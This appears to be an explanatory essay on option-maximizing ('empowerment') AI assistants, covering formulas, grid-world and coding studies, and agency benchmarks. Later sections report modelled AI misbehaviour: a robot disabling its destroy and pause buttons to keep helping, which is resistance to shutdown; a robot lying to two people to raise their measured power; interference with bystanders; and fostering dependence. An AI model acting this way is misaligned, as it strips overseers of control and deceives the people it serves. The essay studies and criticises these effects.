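An AI system built to advance Maya's goals would first have to find out what they are. One way is goal inference, in which the system works out which goal would best explain her actions and then helps her towards it. An option-maximizing assistant skips this step because its objective is to enlarge what a person can bring about, whatever their goals.

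### Why designers avoid inferring goals

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often act in ways that don't serve their goals, may not know what their goals are, and change their minds. A system that pursues a slightly wrong version of someone's goal can harm them. Heitzig and Potham add that the same behaviour can fit several goals, so watching a person for longer may not reveal which one they have.

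Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, show how a robot's wrong guess about a person's goal can become permanent. In their simulation, heavy blocks trap a person on a grid, and a robot can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person is trying to reach. A robot that infers goals updates its guess after each of the person's moves. Sometimes it guesses wrong and puts a block on the square the person wants. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the robot no new evidence, so it never corrects the mistake.

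When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid and the robot inferred the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The person succeeded in only 55% of trials when neither candidate was correct, and in 50% when the robot treated every square as a possible goal. With a robot that ignored goals and increased the number of states the person could reach, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues conclude that inference works better when the possible goals are few and the designer can list them correctly.

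They also give a reason for caution that would remain even if inference were perfect. Suppose heavy objects block a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. The person gets there either way, but is the main actor only in the second case.

### Empowerment in bits

To enlarge someone's options, a robot needs a way to measure them. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure borrowed from communication theory, which treats the world as a channel. A person's actions are the message sent, and the state of the world afterwards is the message received. The better an observer could tell from the later state which actions the person took, the more influence the person had.

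Let A stand for the person's actions and S′ for the resulting state. Empowerment is

𝔈 = max I(A; S′), with the maximum taken over every way of choosing among the actions,

where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is the entropy of the resulting state, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about it before we know what the person does. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what they did. The difference is the mutual information between actions and states.

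The definition of empowerment includes a maximum because a person could choose some actions more often than others, and empowerment is calculated from the mixture that gives the highest result. Du and colleagues note that this mixture is used only in the calculation and never generates behaviour. Like a capability set, empowerment therefore depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it.

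Suppose a person has k options, each of which is certain to lead to a different state. Once we know the action, we know the state, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and only H(S′) is left. The entropy of k possible states is highest, at log₂ k, when all of them are equally likely. The person can make them equally likely by choosing each option equally often, so 𝔈 = log₂ k. Two options give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, also state that without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different resulting states.

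Empowerment therefore ranks sets of options exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count does when each option is certain to lead to a different state. If each way of getting to work is a separate state, {train, walk} gives 1 bit of empowerment and {train, bus, crawl} gives about 1.58. An assistant that maximizes empowerment and could provide only one of these sets would choose the second, which includes crawling.

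Empowerment differs from a simple count of actions when several actions lead to the same state. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones. A red bus and a blue bus count as two options only if the description of the state includes the colour of the bus. The designer who writes that description therefore has to decide when similar options count separately, a question economists have argued about.

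Unreliable options also count for less. Suppose a traveller has two buttons, one for the train and one for the bus, and each button summons the wrong vehicle 10% of the time. Knowing which button the traveller pressed still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which vehicle will come, so empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If each button is wrong half the time, empowerment is 0, because the traveller's choice of button doesn't affect which vehicle comes.

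For longer periods, A is a sequence of actions. In the original version, the sequence is fixed in advance and only the final state matters. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which people can react to what happens and the whole path matters. If no chance is involved, empowerment in this version is log₂ of the number of distinguishable paths, so two routes to the same café count as two, whereas the original version counts them as one.

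### From an agent's own options to another person's

Empowerment began as a measure of an agent's own situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism" and suggest that it could indicate which way evolution tends to go. Du and colleagues instead used it to make one agent help another. They trained an assistant with the reward

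R = R₀ + c · 𝔈(person),

where R₀ covers aims that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment.

Calculating 𝔈 exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. For their study with real people, Du and colleagues roughly approximated 𝔈 by simulating ten random continuations from the current state and measuring how widely the final positions varied.

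The study used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands, but it couldn't see where the flags were. Each of 20 participants played 50 rounds with a copilot trained using the empowerment term and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment-trained copilot and 17% of the time with the other.

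The better copilot mostly helped by slowing and steadying the spacecraft. Participants agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions asked. The result depended on keeping c, the weight on empowerment, small. When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the spacecraft hovering.

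### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues changed the definition so that it would work in larger environments. Instead of looking for the mixture of actions that gives the highest mutual information, they use the actions the person actually takes. They call the result effective empowerment:

𝓔 = the expected value of I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …,

where Iₜ is the mutual information between the person's action at time t and a state some random number of steps later, given the state at time t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later moments less weight.

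This is easier to estimate, because the assistant can learn from examples of the person's behaviour and doesn't have to consider everything the person might have done. Myers and colleagues also think it directs help towards the states a person wants to reach, instead of towards all states equally.

The change has a large effect on unchosen options. If a traveller can either take the train or walk, ordinary empowerment is 1 bit however often they do each. Effective empowerment for this single choice is 0.47 bits if they take the train on nine days out of ten and nothing in the state predicts the exceptions. If they always take the train, effective empowerment is 0, and closing the footpath would not reduce either it or V(S).

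Even a traveller who uses both options can score 0 on effective empowerment, which counts only the part of a person's influence that can't be predicted from the state. Suppose they always take the train on wet days and walk on fine ones, and the state includes the weather. Anyone who knows the state can then predict the choice, so the choice adds no information.

Myers and colleagues also asked when effective empowerment helps people get what they want. They proved that, over a long enough horizon and under certain assumptions,

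√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones and e is about 2.718. A high 𝓔 therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. But the average covers many possible goals, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over all the states of the world. It is like Arrow's F(S) with every preference equally likely. Someone whose goals are unusual could do much worse than the average, and an increase in 𝓔 raises only the guaranteed minimum, which may already be far below what people are getting.

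They tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 on average, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred the cook's reward and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. Both alternatives did worse than an assistant that moved at random, which scored 69. In the other two kitchens, the new method also scored highest, but by a smaller margin. In one of them, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The tests involved no real people, whose behaviour may be harder to learn from than the simulated cook's.

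### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption. The programmer accepts it and then has to fix the part that went wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

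Their method, Empower, prepares each training example as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut represents what the programmer has written so far.
2. Ask a language model how likely the program's actual continuation is, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the continuation up to that point.
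3. Keep the longest continuation for which −log₂(probability) is below a threshold η. This is the same as requiring the probability to stay above 2^(−η).
4. Train the assistant to suggest this continuation and no more.

For example, suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop, and the model gives the next four tokens, which complete the line, probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98. Their joint probability is about 0.86. The next token begins the body of the loop, where the programmer could do many different things, and has a probability of 0.3. Including it would lower the joint probability to 0.26. With η = 0.32, the minimum is about 0.80, so the training example ends with the line. With η = 4, the minimum is about 0.06, and the example would continue into the body of the loop.

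The entropy of a person's next token limits how much information the token can carry about the future, and so limits its empowerment. If the token is easy to predict, its effective empowerment must be low, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict can also have low empowerment. An arbitrary variable name, for example, may be hard to predict and have almost no effect on what the program does. The method therefore finds places where the next token is hard for the model to predict, which will include many important decisions but also some trivial ones.

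The training data consisted of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, each with one attempted solution. Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, wrote the solutions, and Ellis and colleagues didn't remove the incorrect ones. They used the assistant's underlying model, as it was before training, to judge how predictable each continuation was. That model was given the code but not the problem, so a step that the problem makes obvious could still look like a decision. The method needs no ratings or other feedback from people.

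In the simulated tests, a second language model played the programmer. At each turn, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. They compared Empower with assistants that had no extra training and with assistants trained to make suggestions of a fixed or random length. The table shows the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

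| Simulated programmer | Assistant's underlying model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, although its lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. It also did best on a score that penalizes the amount of code the programmer has to read and write. When Llama simulated the programmer, it accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but the finished programs passed less often. These tests compared assistants only with each other, so they don't show how the simulated programmers would have done alone.

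Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B. One was Empower with η = 4, a much looser threshold than the 0.32 in the simulations, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer these two versions.

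| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant (61%), but with 18 people that could easily be chance. Based on the averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so people preferred the assistant that contributed less often.

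That fits the idea that programmers want to make the important decisions themselves. It also fits the simpler explanation that people dislike interruptions and long blocks of code. A comparison with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions but stopped at arbitrary places would help separate the two explanations. All the problems came from or resembled programming competitions. Ellis and colleagues expect that ordinary software may need a better way of estimating what a programmer will write.

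### Counting goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment leaves out goals, which they consider central to power. It also doesn't account for the mistakes people make when they choose. Following Sen, they ask instead how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals. A goal here is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted.

For each goal g, they define an attainment score C as follows:

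- C = 1 if the goal has already been reached.
- C = 0 if it hasn't and nothing further can happen.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the expected value of C at the next step, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

C is therefore a discounted probability of reaching the goal. If γ is 0.9 and the person is certain to reach the goal in exactly three steps, C = 0.9³, or about 0.73. Without discounting, C is the probability that a person with that goal would reach it. The assistant needs a model of how people with a given goal behave, including their habits and errors, but it never estimates which goal the person actually has.

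Individual power combines the scores for all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with the sum taken over every goal and ζ greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. If two situations offer the same chance of reaching a goal, that goal shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher, which leads to a sum over goals. Delaying every goal equally shouldn't change the ranking either, which leads to raising C to an exponent. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated parts of life adds up.

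The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, a person who can choose among four goals, each certain to succeed, has a sum of 4 × 1² = 4, so I is 2 bits. A person with eight goals, each of which would succeed half the time, has a sum of 8 × (1/2)² = 2, so I is only 1 bit. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 4, so I would be 2 bits for both people.

Heitzig and Potham argue from symmetry for setting ζ to 2. If a person has full control over k outcomes, I is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k outcomes and the person has no influence, I is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This symmetry gives no reason to think that people care about reliability to this particular degree.

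Ordinary empowerment is also higher when options are reliable. If each of eight options works half the time, and failures are equally likely to produce any of the other seven results, 𝔈 is about 0.6 bits. Heitzig and Potham add an allowance for the chooser's own unreliability.

When every goal is certain, I is log₂ k, so their measure again ranks option sets by counting. One of their axioms requires that all goals count equally, and the possible goals must cover every state of the world. Sen would ask which goals a person has reason to value. Heitzig and Potham leave that question out because an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to answer it, and because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. They acknowledge that a designer can distort the sum by dividing some goals into more variants than others, which is the red and blue bus problem again.

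Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small grid world. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could open it. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. Nobody had programmed these steps, but the world was small enough for the robot to learn the value of each action in each state separately, which is impossible in a realistic setting.

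Their full objective also combines power over time and across people, because helping one person can take power from another, as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) suggests.

### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximizes empowerment should always add another distinct option, because log₂ k keeps rising with k, the number of distinct options. Heitzig and Potham show that their measure gives a limit if people sometimes choose the wrong thing.

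They assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β (beta) measures how accurately the person chooses. With k options, each leading to a different goal, the one that achieves the person's goal has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. The chance of picking the right one is therefore

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

The same is true for each of the k possible goals, so the person's power is

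I = log₂(k × C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

The first term grows as the menu gets longer, and the last term subtracts more as mistakes become more likely. I is highest when the two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1),

and therefore

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is e² − 1, or about 6.4, so the best whole number of options is 6.

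| Options (k) | Chance of picking the right one (C) | Power (I) | Empowerment (log₂ k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 | 2 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

There is a limit only when ζ is greater than 1, and the best menu gets longer as ζ approaches 1. The best length is also very sensitive to β. A person with β = 3 should get about 19 options, and one with β = 4 about 54. If an assistant assumed that β was 3 when it was 2, it would offer 19 options, and the person's power would be 0.69 bits instead of 1.09.

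Sugden's critics counted the time and effort of comparing 200 pension funds as part of overload, but in this model long menus do harm only by causing mistakes. A saver who spent a miserable weekend finding the right fund would lose no power by this measure. The model also treats every mistake as a complete failure, so someone who wanted the red bus and boarded the blue one would count as having missed their goal just as much as someone who ended up crawling.

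Besides shortening the menu, an assistant can help people choose more accurately, perhaps by sorting the options or labelling them clearly. It has a reason to do this because Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper allows β to vary with the situation. The assistant could also divide a long menu into stages. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, a single list of 36 options gives about 0.13 bits of power. Six categories of six options each give about 2.19 bits, if the person chooses equally accurately at both stages and the extra step takes no significant time. The formula therefore limits how many options an assistant should present at once, though the person can still have many more in total.

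## What option maximization does to a person's control over choices

An assistant that values a person's future options has some reason to leave decisions to that person, because deciding by itself removes most of the outcomes the person might have wanted. The coding assistant that stops where the next step is hard to predict is a small example. Asking for confirmation and making binding commitments are two others, which Heitzig and Potham derive from their measure of power.

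### Asking before acting

In their model, a person wants a robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time the robot asks. The robot chooses in advance how many times in a row, k, it must hear the same order before it acts. If the answers don't match, they start again. The probability of having to start again is q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k, where the last term covers the case in which every answer is wrong and the robot does the wrong thing. Each answer takes one step, and the person discounts each step by γ. The person's attainment score is then

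C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q).

With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the scores are:

| Times the robot must hear the order (k) | Attainment score (C) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |

The robot therefore waits for the order and one confirmation, which cuts the chance that it does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. A third answer would cut the chance further, but not by enough to justify the extra delay.

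The result depends on how patient the person is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot acts on the first order. It also depends on the person's error rate. At 30%, the robot acts only after hearing the order three times, but at 48% it goes back to two, because people who make that many mistakes often fail to confirm an order they meant.

The robot's objective in this model counts only the person's current power. Heitzig and Potham (2025) add that a robot whose objective also counted later power would ask more often, because a person can change their mind while an irreversible order is still pending. This is welcome when the order is to sell a house, but the robot may keep asking after the person would have preferred it to proceed. It does eventually obey, because a person whose orders never took effect could not attain either goal.

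An assistant that maximized ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because ordinary empowerment takes no account of human mistakes. In the model, the robot chooses k, so a person who would rather be obeyed the first time cannot make that choice.

### Saying in advance what it will do

The 2025 paper illustrates commitments with a robot that can do task A or task B and has two buttons. The robot could do A. It could leave the buttons unlabelled and privately plan how to respond to each. Or it could commit to doing A if the person presses the first button and B if they press the second.

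Suppose the person is perfectly rational, delay doesn't matter and ζ, the weight on reliability, is 2. With labelled buttons, both goals are certain to succeed if chosen, which gives the person 1 bit of power. If the robot just does A, only one goal can succeed, which gives 0 bits. With unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, so each goal succeeds half the time. The sum is then 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, and power is −1 bit. By this measure, a robot that responds to people in ways they can't predict is worse than one that ignores them.

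Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a more general result. They assume one perfectly rational person, who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out and whose goals are not about the commitments themselves. Under these assumptions, a fully maximizing robot never loses by committing at the start to what it would have done anyway, and it usually gains, because the person can take the commitment into account when planning.

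A commitment of this kind partly answers Pettit's objection to helpers who can withdraw whenever they like. But the proof assumes that the commitment is binding, and someone would have to make it binding. The robot also decides which options to offer. If it has only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest that it sort the person's possible goals into groups and give each group the button that serves it best. The person can choose freely among the buttons, but someone with an unusual goal may find that none of them serves it well.

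### Who removed the option, and who shaped the preference

Empowerment captures one part of the process aspect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* contrasts it with simpler measures that count any state that can still come about, whoever brings it about. Empowerment counts a state only if the person's own actions make a difference to it. If an official makes Jill a teacher no matter what she does, her empowerment over her career is 0 bits, even if she would have chosen teaching.

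But the measure gives the same number for different causes. Jill has 1.58 bits with three jobs open to her. She has 1 bit whether her society bars women from engineering or nobody is hiring engineers. Natasha has 0 bits if the guardians order her to go out, if they make her stay in and polish shoes, or if a snowstorm traps her at home. If an assistant could open two new careers to Jill by helping to enforce the ban on women in engineering, its objective would favour doing so, because she would go from 1.58 bits to 2.

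Pressure from Jill's village is harder to classify. Heitzig and Potham's robot models what she would do if she had each possible goal. Suppose that, because of the pressure, she would follow through only half the time if she wanted to be an engineer. Her power then falls from 1.58 bits to log₂(1 + 1 + 1/4), or about 1.17. But if the pressure keeps her from ever wanting to be an engineer, her power stays the same, because the sum doesn't depend on which goal she actually has.

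One advantage of this is that Heitzig and Potham's robot gains nothing merely by changing what Jill wants, whereas a system rewarded for satisfying people's goals can do well by steering them towards goals that are easy to satisfy. But the robot isn't penalized for changing what she wants either, or for helping the village to do so.

Effective empowerment, which uses the choices a person actually makes, would fall to 0 once the pressure let everyone predict that Jill would choose teaching. It would also fall to 0 if she had loved teaching since childhood and nobody had ever pressed her.

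### Interference with other people

An assistant can also interfere with people it isn't meant to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in 400 randomly generated worlds, each a grid of 25 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to maximize the user's effective empowerment. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

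The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. Sometimes the assistant occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach, and sometimes it left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user.

Assistants that inferred the user's goal did worse, at 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from worlds where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because it calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander would keep moving. That assumption happened to help the bystander, but it gives them no protection when freezing them would help the user.

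Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased that empowerment in 52% of the 106 worlds where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The new objective still trades the bystander's freedom against the user's, so it would permit interference whenever the user gained enough.

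### False beliefs that increase power

Heitzig and Potham admit that their objective could favour deceiving people about each other. In their example, two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. Their chances of success are:

| | First person succeeds | Second person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
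| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. If both have accurate expectations, one therefore cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot makes each of them believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds three times out of four.

To compare these outcomes, the robot combines the two people's power into P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I). This is the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's formula, and it gives most weight to whoever has least power. With ζ = 2, P is higher if the robot has misled the two people (−1.83 bits) than if their beliefs are accurate (−3.32 bits), so the robot prefers to mislead them.

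The average chance of success rises from 67% to 75%, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that this kind of gain might justify the deception. They also say it is unclear whether such side effects are undesirable in general, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. Anyone who gives the process aspect independent weight will reject that defence, because the robot has arranged what two people do by lying to them, and the one who would have defected had been certain to succeed. A practical objection is that the robot's commitments help people only if they believe it, and they have less reason to believe it once they discover the lie.

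Heitzig and Potham propose adding a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot expects them to do. The penalty would also encourage the robot to share its predictions. But it covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, and a large enough gain in power could still outweigh it.

### Who controls the off switch

The robot may also resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable its pause and destroy buttons. They describe a person's power by the effective number of goals within reach, before taking the logarithm. Suppose this number is 100 while the robot is running and 90 while it isn't. A working button adds slightly to the person's power, because pausing or destroying the robot is one more goal they might have. But each time they use the button, they lose the robot's help.

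With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working only if the person would want it paused less than about 9% of the time. For someone whose number would fall to 50 without the robot, that limit drops to about 1% by the same equations.

The people most likely to lose the pause button are therefore those who most want to use it and those who depend most on the robot. Pettit's prisoner has similar control, which lasts only as long as the prisoner prefers to stay inside. A designer could wire in a pause button that the robot can't disable, but the person would then have that control because of the designer's choice, not because the objective favours it.

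### Options that depend on the assistant

One of the four questions about helpers is whether the result would change to match if the person wanted something different. Heitzig and Potham's measure does well on this question because, under this measure, a person has the most power when they would get whichever outcome they wanted. The person's ability to take back a decision is less secure because the robot controls the buttons.

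The measure is worst at capturing whether the helper could withdraw its help. The robot calculates each attainment score from what it plans to do, so an option that exists only while the robot cooperates counts in full. Pettit's subjects with a generous ruler would score as highly as citizens with a legal right to the same services, if the ruler were sure to stay generous.

Suppose a robot can carry a disabled woman to any of eight places, including her home, whenever she asks. It could instead build a ramp that would let her reach six of them by herself. Carrying her gives 3 bits and the ramp gives 2.58, so the robot carries her, and she can't leave the house if it ever stops.

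Heitzig and Potham sketch a fix in an appendix. The robot would plan as if, at each step, it had some chance of breaking down and doing nothing from then on. They suggest setting this chance above 1 − γᵣ, where γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. If γᵣ is 0.99, the chance would be more than 1% per step.

We can see the effect in the woman's case by considering a single later moment and setting the formula's remaining parameters to 1. The robot then prefers whichever plan has the lower average value of 1/n, where n is the number of places she can reach. If f is the chance that it has broken down by then, the averages are

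(1 − f)/8 + f for carrying her, and 1/6 for the ramp.

The ramp is better if f exceeds about 4.8%. But if it would let her reach only two places, f would have to exceed about 43%. The repair is therefore weakest when the robot has little to offer except its continued help, and people in that position depend on that help the most.

In a stricter version, the robot assumes that it might become corrupted and start working to reduce human power. This version is closer to Pettit's concern, because a helper who turns hostile is more dangerous than one who stops helping, and it might give the robot a reason to keep the destroy button working. However, the calculation works only for one setting of the parameter that controls how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham have not tested either version.

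Both versions also treat the loss of help as an accident. They encourage the robot to leave people better prepared for it, which is valuable, but the robot and whoever runs it can still withdraw that help at will. Only an outside guarantee, such as a contract or a legal right to the service, would change that.

### What current assistants do

Researchers have studied ordinary chat assistants on a much larger scale than option-maximizing ones. The results show which kinds of control people lose in practice and whether a measure of options would detect the loss. They can't show how well option maximization works as an objective, because developers did not train the ordinary assistants to pursue it.

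Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The average scores, as percentages of the maximum, were:

| Behaviour | Average score |
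|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Asking clarifying questions is the closest of these to asking for confirmation. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on it, but four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. All 25 models are now at least a year old.

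In the tests on important decisions, users asked the model to make a decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on the answer. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest on these tests, at 59.5%, and xAI's scored lowest, at 17.8%. In the tests on avoiding value manipulation, users had odd values, such as a love of palindromes, and models were scored on whether they respected those values or steered the user towards something more conventional, such as money. Anthropic's models scored lowest on these, at 25.1%. A model can therefore be good at leaving decisions to people and still push them towards particular values.

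Some of these scores are open to dispute. If someone sincerely asks an assistant to decide for them, refusing overrides their wish to delegate. Sen would say that a person has indirect control when a decision is made as they want. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what supports agency, and they warn developers against treating the scores as targets. They also asked 468 people to grade 900 of the replies. The grading model's scores agreed moderately well with the average human score, and better than one person's scores agreed with the average of the others'. But every test was a single message from an imaginary user, so the benchmark can't show how real people's control changes over a long conversation.

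In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the person to act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

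Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development.

In the conversations where people risked acting against their values, the assistant often wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives, sometimes with instructions about timing. Many people appeared to send these word for word and come back for the next one. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message may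 never tell the assistant.

Some people had also come to depend on the assistant for everyday decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if they end up with false beliefs, judgements that aren't their own or actions that don't fit their values, but not for dependence alone. Someone who lost a skill but still acted on their own values would not count. Pettit would still see a problem in some of the cases this excludes, because a person can be at a helper's mercy long before anything goes wrong.

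People gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general. Training an assistant on approval could therefore reward it for taking over people's decisions. An option-maximizing assistant would avoid that incentive, since its objective doesn't depend on approval. But ordinary empowerment wouldn't reflect the problem with the scripted messages either, because the sender could have written anything. Effective empowerment would fall if someone always sent whatever the assistant drafted, since the draft would predict what they did. The assistant would then have a reason to leave more of the writing to them, even if they sent its drafts only because each one said exactly what they meant.

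## What option maximization does for a person's goals and well-being

An assistant can leave people in full control of their choices and still do little for their goals or well-being. Ordinary empowerment does not refer to goals, so Heitzig and Potham's measure of power is the better one to test against Sen's distinction between agency and well-being.

### Goals as sets of states

In the model, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as those in which Maya is comfortable or those in which the patients recover. The model does not record that the first goal is about Maya's own life and the second is about other people's. Under an axiom called neutrality, both count equally.

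Suppose the only possible goals for a doctor are practising at home and practising abroad. Maya, the doctor who would leave a comfortable practice to work in a very poor country, can attain only the first before she comes into money, so her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Once she can afford the fare, she can attain both, and her power is 1 bit. A second doctor already works abroad and longs for a comfortable practice at home, but can't afford to return. Money raises this doctor's power from 0 bits to 1 as well. Sen would say that the money mainly widened Maya's agency freedom and the other doctor's well-being freedom, but the measured gain in power is the same.

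This even-handedness helps people like Maya, because an assistant that promoted only her well-being would have no reason to pay for her journey. But agency freedom concerns the goals a person regards as important or has reason to hold, and the measure counts every other goal too. Suppose the assistant can either pay the fare or buy paint that would let Maya have her surgery in either of two new colours. She can attain two goals with the fare and three with the paint, counting the present colour. The assistant therefore buys the paint, which gives her more power, at 1.58 bits.

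The measure also has trouble distinguishing goals a person achieves from goals that come about without her. Suppose Maya has the fare. In one situation, the patients abroad will recover only if she goes. In another, a new clinic will cure them whatever she does. The goal "the patients recover" gets an attainment score of 1 in both. Whether her total power differs depends on which other goals are on the list.

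| Possible goal | Only Maya can cure them | The clinic cures them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Maya lives at home | 1 | 1 |
| Maya lives abroad | 1 | 1 |
| The patients recover | 1 | 1 |
| The patients stay ill | 1 | 0 |
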